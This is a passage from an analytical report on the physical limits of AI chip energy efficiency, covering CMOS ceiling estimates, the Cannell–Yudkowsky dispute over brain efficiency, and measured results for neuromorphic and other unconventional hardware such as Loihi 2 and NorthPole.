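where c is about one half, N is the number of gates and k is the number of neighbouring gates that must fail together. At low voltage a failed gate only lets the signal sag a little further, and the next healthy gate restores it. At the lowest voltage tested, k was about 8. If one gate in a hundred fails, a circuit of 10,000 gates then fails with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

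McCourt and colleagues suggest that chips built this way could run AI models with 10 to 100 times less energy. They have not built one, and their result covers only failures caused by manufacturing differences, not leakage or random errors. They propose to limit leakage by splitting the arithmetic into very short stages, so that few transistors sit idle, and to correct errors with redundant codes, one of which needs 19 bits to represent a 12-bit number. Their energy comparison starts from 1 volt, and starting from 0.7 volts would halve the saving from lower voltage.

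### Wires, memory and number format

The paper estimates wire length from the H100. The chip's transistors are about 100 nanometres apart, and its power use implies about 240 nanometres of wire for each one. That is five times the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates, and the paper assumes this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. Both ends of the range for L depend on the ratio. But the 240-nanometre figure assumes that the chip runs at 1 volt and that all of its 700 watts go to charging wires. The formula squares the voltage, so using 0.7 volts instead would give about 490 nanometres. Subtracting the power used by memory and transistors would lower the estimate again, so the error could go either way.

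A more serious omission is memory. The model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, which is legitimate for calculating an upper limit but makes that limit loose. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from a chip's main memory now takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit parameter takes about 20 picojoules. At the ceiling, an operation takes 0.0002 picojoules. A chip would have to use each parameter it fetched about 94,000 times before the arithmetic consumed as much energy as the fetch. For 16-bit numbers on the H100, the corresponding figure is about 110. Unless memory improves nearly as much as arithmetic, chips will stop getting much more efficient long before they reach the ceiling. The omission also biases the comparison with the brain in favor of chips.

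The assumption that energy per operation grows with the square of a number's length overstates the saving from shorter numbers on present hardware. It is reasonable for a bare multiplier, which combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, but the energy needed to store and move a number grows only in proportion to its length. The H100 performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per joule, where the square rule predicts four times as many. Rubin performs nearly nine times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations per joule, where the rule predicts 16 times as many. If energy grew in proportion to length, the 16-bit ceiling would be 840 times the H100's efficiency, and the trend would take 20 years to reach it instead of 16.

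### What the industry expects

The engineering association IEEE publishes the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), in which industry and academic experts forecast chip technology 15 years ahead. They expect much slower efficiency gains than the trend in AI chips suggests. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), the chapter on mainstream chips, forecasts that switching energy will fall by about 11% with each manufacturing generation, against a target of more than 30%. Over the six generations from 2020 to 2034, this would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.8. Frank and Lewis (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, read the 2022 edition as forecasting only a twofold efficiency gain by 2037.

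The roadmap forecasts what manufacturers will achieve by a certain date and leaves out much of what chip designers can add, so it does not contradict the 207-fold estimate. But it shows how much progress the estimate assumes. The 2022 edition forecasts that by 2037 the voltage will fall to 0.6 volts, the gate pitch will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres, and the capacitance of wires will stay the same. Ho and colleagues use these values as the pessimistic ends of their ranges. With these values and 300 wires per operation, the wire term alone limits chips to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule. That is only 11 times the H100's efficiency by the square rule, and efficiency growing 40% a year would reach it in about 7 years.

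Even so, chips at that level would be about 7 times as efficient as Olin-Ammentorp's upper estimate for the brain, if 4-bit multiplications are the right comparison.

Some people in the industry expect much more. According to Bits&Chips' *chip shrinking in the era of system scaling*, Mark Liu, the chair of the chip manufacturer TSMC, predicted in 2021 that "energy-efficient performance" would continue to double every two years, and showed a chart that extended the trend to 2040, a gain of about 700-fold. But this measure divides a chip's operations per second by the energy per operation, so it also rises when chips get faster without using less energy per operation.

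The roadmap's own date for the end of conventional shrinking has moved later. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported on a white paper that predicted the end by about 2024. Three years later, IEEE expected it around 2028.

### Newer estimates

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate that one of today's most advanced transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules to switch (1 attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). Ho and colleagues allow Q to be at most 1 attojoule, so even their pessimistic case requires transistors to become at least 30 times as efficient. Mamaluy and colleagues also put the practical floor for error-free logic at about 0.4 attojoules, and roughly three quarters of the sampled values of Q are lower than that. A chip could still work below this floor if its task tolerated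 occasional errors, as running a neural network does.

Their figures allow a rough check on the ceiling. The most efficient digital circuits use about 0.1 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-and-add, as much energy as some 2,500 transistor switches. If each switch used only the minimum of 0.4 attojoules, a chip could perform 10¹⁵ multiply-and-adds per joule. Ho and colleagues' ceiling, converted to 8-bit operations, is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ per joule. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations start from thermal noise and the check assumes that wires improve as much as transistors.

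*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the efficiency ceiling far lower, estimating that CMOS chips need at least about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. Rubin's rated 4-bit speed already implies only 53 to 67 femtojoules per operation, so the 100-femtojoule minimum does not hold for numbers this short.

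Mamaluy and colleagues report that a US Department of Energy roadmap sets targets of a 100-fold gain in the efficiency of microelectronics within a decade and a 1,000-fold gain within two. The second target exceeds the central estimate of the ceiling for conventional chips. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that meeting such targets will require hardware that does not rely on digital CMOS.

### The leakage forecast that failed

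In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap wrongly predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. The prediction seemed well supported, because leakage had grown from about 0.01% of the power used for switching, when the smallest features on chips measured 1 micrometre, to about 10% at 0.1 micrometres. In 2013, researchers found that switching still used most of the power, and a 2014 study of one AI processor put leakage at under 2%.

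Ho and colleagues point to FinFETs, which leak thousands of times less than the flat transistors before them. FinFETs cannot be the whole explanation, because they spread only in the 2010s, after the predicted date. Engineers had also stopped lowering supply voltages as they once did, which limited leakage. According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, the insulating layer in transistors had become about as thin as physics allowed, and manufacturers needed radical design changes to continue.

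The forecasters correctly predicted that flat transistors would leak more current as they shrank, but they wrongly assumed that manufacturers would keep making the same transistor in the same way. Manufacturers had a strong reason to change it, because leakage could have consumed most of a chip's power.

The 2023 ceiling could be misleading in a similar way. It allows for new transistor shapes, but it covers only digital chips that represent information by electric charge, erase information as they compute, and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes analogue, optical, in-memory and reversible designs, as well as materials such as carbon nanotubes. If one of these succeeded, the ceiling could be correct for CMOS and still be of little use for predicting how efficient AI will become.

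The ceiling is also hard to test. A 2005 estimate put the maximum for the technology of the day at about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule, but it had no error range, so Ho and colleagues could not tell whether later chips contradicted it. Their own estimate has a range, and a conventional chip that performed more than 1.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations per joule, two standard deviations above the mean, would clearly contradict it. But Rubin reaches less than half a percent of the mean, and an upper limit would not be disproved if chips stopped improving well below it. For the next decade, the better test is whether voltage, gate pitch and wire capacitance fall faster than the roadmap projects.

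## The dispute over how close the brain is to physical limits

How far chips could surpass the brain's efficiency depends partly on how much energy the brain wastes. Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the brain's energy use is probably within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a conventional computer of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum for its temperature, in a passage Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

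Yudkowsky argues that the brain is inefficient and cites this as a reason to think that machines can far surpass it. Cannell accepts that if the brain were a million times less efficient than practical limits allow, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching the brain, and that AI systems that sped up research might achieve the same gains much sooner. At 40% a year, the recent trend for AI chips, those gains would take 41 years. But if the brain is already near the limit, matching it will use up most of the improvement that physics allows.

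Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, doubts that the answer matters much. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he argued that AI labour could be cheap even if it used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. Cannell agreed that chips are scarcer than electricity for now. But he put the world's power production at under 5 trillion watts, which could run only 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each.

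### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts from the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, or 0.02 electronvolts (1 electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A device that holds a bit with so little energy is useless, because random thermal motion flips the bit about half the time. The chance of an error is roughly

P(error) = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the energy barrier that protects the bit. At 0.1 electronvolts the device makes one or two errors in every hundred operations, and at 1 electronvolt errors become very rare. Cannell takes these two values as the cost of an unreliable and a reliable bit. They are about 6 and 56 times the Landauer limit.

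He gives the error rate at 1 electronvolt as 10⁻²⁵, but the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that rate, a chip with 10¹⁰ transistors switching a billion times a second would make more than a hundred errors a second, rather than the two a month he calculates. An error rate of 10⁻²⁵ takes about 1.5 electronvolts, so correcting the mistake slightly raises his minimum.

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long (roughly the wavelength of an electron at this energy), and assumes that a signal loses one bit's worth of energy in each tile. A reliable signal would use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and an unreliable one would use a tenth as much. Real wires on chips use about this much energy, which Cannell regards as strong support for the model.

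He applies the same cost to the brain's axons and dendrites, whose combined length is about 10⁹ metres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If they carry 10 bits a second, the minimum power for reliable signals is

10 bits per second × 10¹⁸ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre = 1 watt

Unreliable signals would need about 0.1 watts.

Cannell estimates that synapses need a similar amount of energy because they are analogue. A synapse represents a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane, and that count fluctuates at random. With N particles, the relative fluctuation is about 1/√N, so a precision of B bits takes about 2²ᴮ particles. For 8 bits this is 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, 100,000 particles use about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, so its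 synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

By Cannell's estimates, wires and synapses together need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum. If the brain uses 20 watts, the more common estimate, the ratio is 10 to 100. His conclusion that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit therefore depends on the upper ends of his ranges.

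The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that synapses have 8 bits of precision. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, at about 5 bits. A 5-bit synapse needs only about 1,000 particles, which would cut the minimum power for all the brain's synapses to between 0.002 and 0.02 watts. Cannell anticipates this objection, arguing that energy rises so steeply with precision that the most precise synapses dominate the total, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well.

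If 8 bits is right, the argument also limits how much computation the brain can do. At 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, 10 watts can power 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundredth of the 10¹⁸ that Liang assumes. Cannell uses this reasoning to reject the upper part of Carlsmith's range.

The words "of its size" matter because the energy lost in wires grows with their length. Cannell estimates that a computer as capable as the brain could have a tenth of the brain's radius, or perhaps a hundredth. At a tenth of the radius, the wires would need only 0.01 to 0.1 watts. He argues that heat rules this out, because a brain that small would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it gave off 10 watts. But he assumes that the brain loses heat only by radiation. By the same formula, as he notes, a full-sized brain would boil its blood without active cooling. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about how small a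 liquid-cooled machine could be.

### Must a reliable bit waste its energy?

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed each of these steps in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but physics does not require the computer to turn all of that energy into heat. A machine could recover most of it when erasing the bit, so the unavoidable loss is about 0.02 electronvolts however reliable the bit is.

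No physical law requires multiplication to be analogue, either. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at 0.32 electronvolts, the energy needed to erase 16 bits, compared with about 6,000 electronvolts in Cannell's analogue synapse. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

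Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which people already know how to build. These computers, which include the brain, do not recover the energy of a bit when they erase it. He called the 0.32-electronvolt figure nonsense because it leaves out the wires and internal steps of a working multiplier. A circuit could reach that figure only with reversible computing, which nobody has yet made practical on a large scale.

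DaemonicSigil successfully argues against a thermodynamic limit, but Cannell's reply defends an engineering limit. DaemonicSigil had complained about this difference. A better device can overcome an engineering limit, while the laws of thermodynamics have held through several revolutions in physics. Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

### Wires and cables

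A more serious problem with Cannell's model of wires is that it fails even for ordinary copper. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals cross the wire so fast that the voltage rises along its whole length at once. Cannell's model treats this wire as 100,000 separate bits, one per nanometre, each copied from the one before. But the parts of the wire never hold different values, so nothing has to be erased to make them match, and the Landauer limit does not apply to each nanometre.

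Charging the wire takes the most energy, and that energy rises with the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to be well above the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both, so by these figures their wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as the signals need.

Byrnes also explains why Cannell's figure matches real chips. Suppose a wire has a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre, runs at half a volt, and changes its value for half of the bits it carries. The energy per bit is then

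½ × 9 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.5² = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per metre

or 11 femtojoules per millimetre. Cannell's range is 10 to 100. The agreement that he took as support for his model therefore follows just as well from standard electronics and the voltage that transistors happen to need.

Lowering that voltage is hard. Byrnes suggests putting a tiny voltage converter at each transistor, or replacing transistors with mechanical switches that respond to a few millivolts. Researchers have demonstrated some of these ideas in the laboratory, but he does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

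Long cables provide a direct counterexample to Cannell's model. Ege Erdil, one of the authors of the CMOS ceiling estimate, suggested looking for one, and a commenter called spxtr worked through the numbers for 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation. If 1 watt of signal enters the cable at 5 gigahertz, about 0.9 watts turns into heat along the way. Given the thermal noise at the far end, the cable could carry at most 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is

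0.9 watts / (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 10⁵ millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of the lowest value in Cannell's range and about a fiftieth of what the cable would lose if each nanometre dissipated only the Landauer minimum. The calculation assumes perfect coding and ignores the electronics at both ends, so a real link would use more energy. But the margin is wide, and Cannell's model is meant to predict the heat lost in the cable itself.

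Cannell answered that he had been describing a trade-off between size and energy. A footnote in his essay had mentioned trade-offs between a wire's diameter, speed and energy. Thick cables use less energy per bit, but neither a chip nor a brain has room for them. This narrower claim is plausible, but it needs evidence about thin wires, which the tile model no longer provides.

### Ten thousand molecules per impulse

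Yudkowsky's main objection concerned the chemistry of signaling between neurons. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry an impulse across a synapse. Thousands of ions then flow through the receiving cell's membrane, and the cells spend energy pumping the molecules and ions back. In the comments on the prize announcement, he asked how a process with so many irreversible steps could be within even three orders of magnitude of the physical limit.

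Cannell answered that a synapse does more than pass on one bit. It stores a connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and adjusts it as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 electronvolt, and that its wires would use about ten times as much energy as the transistors. In his view, the many particles are needed to average out noise. He also noted that the number his theory predicts matches published estimates of how many ions cross the membrane.

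That match shows that a synapse moves about as many ions as 8-bit precision would require, but not that the brain achieves that precision when it uses them. Cannell cites precision measurements based on the sizes of synapses, which indicate how finely the brain can store a connection strength. A single transmission may be much less precise, because synapses release their chemicals partly at random.

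Another commenter objected that Cannell was measuring the arithmetic needed to model a synapse. Simulating a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but the gas is not doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The commenter added that even if each synapse is efficient, the synapses may not work together efficiently. Cannell replied that people count a chip's FLOP in the usual way even when a program wastes most of them, and that how well a system uses its hardware is a separate question of software. This is a fair defence of his claim about energy per operation, but a machine might still use far less energy per task than the brain by needing fewer operations.

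### The prize for checking the claims

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but could not assess it himself. In April 2023 he announced the $250 prize, inviting people to check the technical claims. He said he would reward entries that advanced the debate, without judging who was right. DaemonicSigil's post did not convince him at first, because he thought it relied on exotic reversible computers that Cannell had explicitly excluded.

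The contest drew more than 100 detailed comments. In July 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel named four winners: Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes. Each received $150 from a pool funded by Gietelink Oldenziel, Eli Tyre and Cannell. All four winners had challenged Cannell's physics, but under the contest rules the prizes were not a judgment that he was wrong.

Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but in his announcement of the winners he said he had become "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model of wires was probably invalid and wanted its claims set out in more detail and peer reviewed. He still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible. He called himself a layman on the subject, so the calculations are better evidence than his conclusion.

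### Computing and communicating in the cortex

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, out of the 20 watts available to the whole brain. They count neurons combining their inputs as computation and neurons sending signals over long distances as communication.

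The 3.5 watts is 3.5 to 35 times Cannell's minimum for the brain's wiring, which roughly fits his claim. The 0.1 watts fits less well, because his minimum for synapses is 0.1 to 1 watt, and no process can use less energy than a true minimum. Part of the explanation may be that his figure covers the whole brain while the 0.1 watts covers only the cortex, or that some of the energy used by synapses was counted as communication instead. If these differences don't explain the mismatch, his minimum is probably too high.

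Levy and Calvert also find that a neuron's computing uses about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. If the ideal is the Landauer limit, a hundred-millionth of 0.1 watts would be enough for about 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second, or very roughly 20 bits a second for each of the cortex's 20 billion or so neurons. The factor of 10⁸ therefore seems to be based only on the information a neuron produces, not on the thousands of multiplications that Cannell attributes to its synapses.

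Computing uses only 0.1 of the cortex's 3.6 watts, so even a 10⁸-fold improvement in its efficiency would reduce the total by less than 3%. To do much better, a machine with the same layout as the brain would have to use less energy to send signals, so the dispute about wires matters more than the one about synapses.

Communication also uses most of the energy in chips, because they have to fetch numbers from memory. Cannell calculates that a graphics processor would use about 3,000 joules to read 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times fewer numbers. The criticism of Cannell's tile model doesn't affect this part of his argument, because it relies only on the energy that wires on real chips use today.

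### Which limit, and what would settle it

Much of the gap between Cannell's and Yudkowsky's estimates comes from using different limits. If each synaptic operation erased 16 bits, as in DaemonicSigil's digital multiplication, the brain would need 1.6 × 10¹⁵ to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ erasures a second at Cannell's rate of operations. At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts would allow 7 × 10²¹. The brain would therefore use about 400,000 to 4 million times the minimum energy, a range that includes Yudkowsky's figure of half a million.

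| Estimate | Limit used | How far the brain is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | Analogue synapses and dissipative wires in a computer of the brain's size | 5 to 50 times |
| Yudkowsky | Thermodynamic limit at the brain's temperature | 500,000 times |
| DaemonicSigil's 16 erasures per operation | Landauer limit | 400,000 to 4 million times |
| Levy and Calvert | Ideal energy per bit for a neuron's computing | 10⁸ times |

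Experts, including physicists, told Carlsmith that the brain falls far short of the Landauer limit. This contradicts the claim that the brain is near thermodynamic limits, but not Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers. The choice of limit greatly affects forecasts. If machines' efficiency grows by 40% a year, they would reach Cannell's limit 5 to 12 years after parity with the brain, and Yudkowsky's 39 years after parity.

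The disagreement about wires was a real dispute over physics, and Cannell's critics had the stronger case because no law requires a wire to lose a fixed amount of energy per nanometre. How much better a practical machine could do remains uncertain, but measurements could help answer that.

For synapses, the most useful measurement would be how much information a single impulse conveys in a living brain, rather than how precisely the synapse stores its strength. If an impulse conveyed 2 bits, Cannell's formula would require 16 particles instead of 65,000, and the minimum for synapses would fall about 4,000-fold. Researchers would also need to find out how much of that precision affects behaviour, because any precision the brain doesn't use is wasted.

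Engineers could measure the energy per bit in thin, densely packed wires running at a few millivolts, including the energy used by the converters or switches at each end. One experimental chip that Cannell cites used about 40 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. A dense chip that worked reliably on less than 1 femtojoule per bit per millimetre would refute his narrower claim too.

Progress in commercial chips will also test his view. In 2022 he expected the energy efficiency of graphics processors to improve less than tenfold before conventional designs reached their limit, whereas the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling allows a 207-fold gain over the H100. Since the H100, the energy efficiency of Nvidia's chips in 16-bit arithmetic has improved only 1.2 to 1.6 times, which is consistent with both estimates. A gain of more than tenfold at the same precision would show that he had set the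 limit too low.

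## Brain-inspired and other unconventional hardware

Some forecasters expect unconventional hardware to close any efficiency gap that remains between conventional chips and brains. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by three engineers at the University of Pennsylvania, compares six classes of hardware: digital CMOS, analogue chips, hybrids of digital and analogue, neuromorphic chips, quantum processors paired with ordinary ones, and fault-tolerant quantum computers. Neuromorphic chips copy features of nervous systems, such as spikes and memory placed beside computation. According to the survey, hybrid designs using analogue and in-memory neuromorphic computing could become 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as the CMOS of 2020 within 10 to 20 years. Fault-tolerant quantum computers could improve efficiency by a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁶, but only in the second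 half of the century and for narrow classes of algorithms.

These factors come from trends, theoretical estimates and the authors' judgement, not from measurements of finished computers. The baseline is also weak because it is a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, while Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, used a 7-nanometre one. One of the three engineers, Deep Jariwala, helped develop a type of memory that the survey recommends.

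A gain of 10 to 100 times over 10 to 20 years equals 12% to 58% a year. AI chips have recently improved by about 40% a year, which would give a 29-fold gain in ten years and an 840-fold gain in twenty if it continued. Much of the forecast range is therefore below the existing trend, and new designs matter most if conventional chips fall behind that trend as they approach the CMOS ceiling.

### How each design saves energy

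A conventional AI chip multiplies blocks of numbers on a fixed schedule, whether or not the numbers affect the result. In an event-driven chip, a circuit does nothing until it receives a spike, a brief signal from another artificial neuron. If one neuron in twenty is active at a given moment, the chip can skip about 95% of the multiplications. Intel's Loihi 2 works this way, sending only non-zero messages between its 120 cores. The saving depends on the network the chip runs and shrinks as more neurons become active.

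Placing memory beside the computation saves most of the energy used to fetch parameters. IBM's NorthPole has 256 cores, each with 0.75 megabytes of memory next to its multipliers. The parameters stay in the cores, and only inputs and results move on or off the chip. Cannell predicted that AI hardware would become more brain-like in this respect. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space. A NorthPole chip holds 224 megabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of separate memory, about 360 times as much.

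Analogue in-memory computing goes further and multiplies inside the memory itself. A grid of wires has a small memory device at each crossing, and the device's conductance G (how easily it lets current through) stores one parameter. A voltage V on an input wire drives a current G × V through the device, and currents that meet on the same output wire add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

So the grid performs thousands of multiply-and-adds in one step. But the devices vary and their conductance drifts, and converting the currents back into digital numbers uses energy. IBM's HERMES chip, which works this way, reaches 2.5 trillion operations per joule in its more precise mode and 9.8 trillion in its less precise one. The H100's rating for 8-bit arithmetic is about 2.8 trillion, or 5.7 trillion if you count the multiplications by zero that it skips.

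An optical chip multiplies two numbers by dimming a beam of light to a chosen fraction, and it adds numbers by collecting several beams at a detector. Light also carries data without the energy needed to charge a wire. Most of the chip's energy goes into lasers and converting signals between light and electricity. Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its optical processor ran standard image and language networks, performing 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, or about 60% of the H100's rating.

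Reversible chips recover the energy stored in their wires instead of turning it all into heat. Charging a wire of capacitance C abruptly to voltage V wastes ½CV². If the circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time T, through a resistance R, the waste is only about

(RC / T) × CV²

so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much. The chip is then slower, and its owner needs more chips for the same work. Vaire, a start-up, showed in 2025 that a test chip could recover energy in simple circuits, which is a long way from running a neural network.

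Thermodynamic computing uses thermal noise, which other chips use energy to suppress. Some AI models produce their output by drawing many random samples, and a noisy circuit can generate these with little energy. Extropic, another start-up, claimed in 2025 that its design could match graphics processors on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. It based this claim on a model of a future chip rather than on measurements.

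### Results on language models

The best evidence comes from tests that run a whole neural network on a chip. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters for Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Each weight in the model's main layers can take only three values, one of which is zero, so the chip can add instead of multiplying and can skip about 35% of the weights. They estimate that Loihi 2 would use 0.405 joules per token when serving one user. Two models of similar size used at least 0.72 and 0.79 joules per token on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small processor for robots and other devices.

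This apparent saving of nearly half is uncertain because the researchers ran only one block of the model on a single chip and estimated the full model's performance from preliminary tests. The Loihi model is also less accurate. It averages about 40% on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%, compared with 51% for Qwen, one of the Jetson models.

Loihi 2 also loses much of its advantage when reading a prompt instead of writing a reply. At the prompt length that suits Qwen best, the Jetson uses only 1.2 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2. On a 16,000-token prompt, an H100 running the same model as Loihi 2 uses about a quarter as much energy per token.

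IBM's tests of NorthPole are more complete. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) report that 16 NorthPole cards running a 3-billion-parameter model for writing code produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. But the NorthPole system was serving 28 requests at once and the H100 only one. NorthPole's advantage falls to a factor of 9 when the H100 serves 16 requests, and to a factor of 2.2 against Nvidia's smaller L4 card serving 64.

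IBM compared the systems this way because it wanted fast replies as well as low energy use. NorthPole produced a token for each user every millisecond, which no GPU in the test could do at any batch size. The 72.7 figure is therefore fair for someone who needs very fast replies, but it is a poor guide to the least energy each chip can use per token.

The test's power figures also favoured NorthPole, because Appuswamy and colleagues measured the power of the NorthPole cards but assumed a fixed figure for each GPU, such as 700 watts for the H100, whatever the batch size. Accuracy in a test of Python programming was similar, at 0.292 on NorthPole and 0.300 on a GPU. The NorthPole model used 4-bit numbers for most of its calculations and 8-bit numbers for the rest, including its output layer, while the GPUs in the speed test used 4-bit parameters with 16-bit intermediate results.

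DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, then ran IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model on 84 cards in six servers. This version matched the original model's accuracy, averaging 56.8 on 19 tests against the original's 56.4. The whole installation drew 10 kilowatts and produced 10,341 tokens per second for 28 users, or about 1 joule per token.

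They give no GPU comparison, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports measurements of another 8-billion-parameter model, from the Qwen family, on a single H100. These measurements cover only the GPU. The table shows the results together.

| System | Model size | Requests at once | Joules per token | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (estimate) | 370 million | 1 | 0.41 | Not directly comparable |
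| Jetson Orin Nano | 400–500 million | 1 | 0.72–0.79 | Processors and input/output |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 3 billion | 28 | 0.024 | Cards |
| H100 | 3 billion | 1 | 1.7 | Card, assumed power |
| H100 | 3 billion | 16 | 0.21 | Card, assumed power |
| L4 | 3 billion | 64 | 0.052 | Card, assumed power |
| NorthPole, 84 cards | 8 billion | 28 | 1.0 | Cards and servers |
| H100 | 8 billion | 1 | 4.7 | GPU |
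| H100 | 8 billion | 64 | 0.10 | GPU |

For the larger model, an H100 with a full batch appears to use less energy than NorthPole. The NorthPole cards alone, at their typical maximum of 55 watts each, use up to 0.45 joules per token, more than four times the H100's 0.10. The models and prompt lengths differ, so the exact ratio means little.

NorthPole probably does worse here because of its small memory. The system must keep its record of each conversation on the chips, which limits it to 28 requests at once at this length. Each request passes through the cards in sequence, so 28 are too few to keep 84 cards busy. Smaller networks avoid this problem. On image recognition, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a chip made with a similar 12-nanometre process, according to The Next Platform.

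Staff of Intel and IBM took part in the tests of their own companies' chips, and no independent group appears to have reproduced them.

### From the device to the whole system

A new device reduces the energy of only part of a computation. Suppose that part uses a share f of the total energy, and the device makes it s times cheaper. The whole system then becomes more efficient by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

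If multiplication takes 60% of a system's energy and a new device does it with a hundredth of the energy, the system uses 0.4 + 0.6/100 = 0.406 of the original energy. This makes it about 2.5 times more efficient.

| Share of energy affected | Part becomes 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

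At 55 watts each, the 84 cards in IBM's 8-billion-parameter system account for at most 46% of its 10 kilowatts. The servers' own processors, memory, fans and power supplies use the rest. Even if the cards used no energy, the system would be less than 1.9 times as efficient as it is now.

Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that the logic for one digital multiply-and-add uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules, while whole systems of AI chips use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. By these estimates, logic uses at most half of a system's energy, so eliminating that use would at most double the system's efficiency. The range for whole systems looks high, since the H100's rating implies 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, and the Colossus supercomputer would use about 4 when running at 40% of its rated speed. If whole systems do use less energy than estimated, logic accounts for a larger share of it, and more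 efficient multipliers would help more.

They also explain why a neuromorphic chip built from digital CMOS is still subject to the limits of CMOS transistors. It can save energy only by using fewer operations and moving less data. To get below those limits, Mamaluy and colleagues favour analogue circuits that replace the thousands of transistor switches in a multiplication with a few movements of charge. One such circuit needs two transistors and a capacitor, and they estimate that it uses 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. This estimate covers only the device, so the formula above still applies to any computer that uses it.

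Forecasts of parity depend heavily on whether they use device gains or system gains. With chips improving by 40% a year, a 100-fold gain equals nearly 14 years of ordinary progress, while a 2.5-fold gain equals less than 3.

### What earlier programmes delivered

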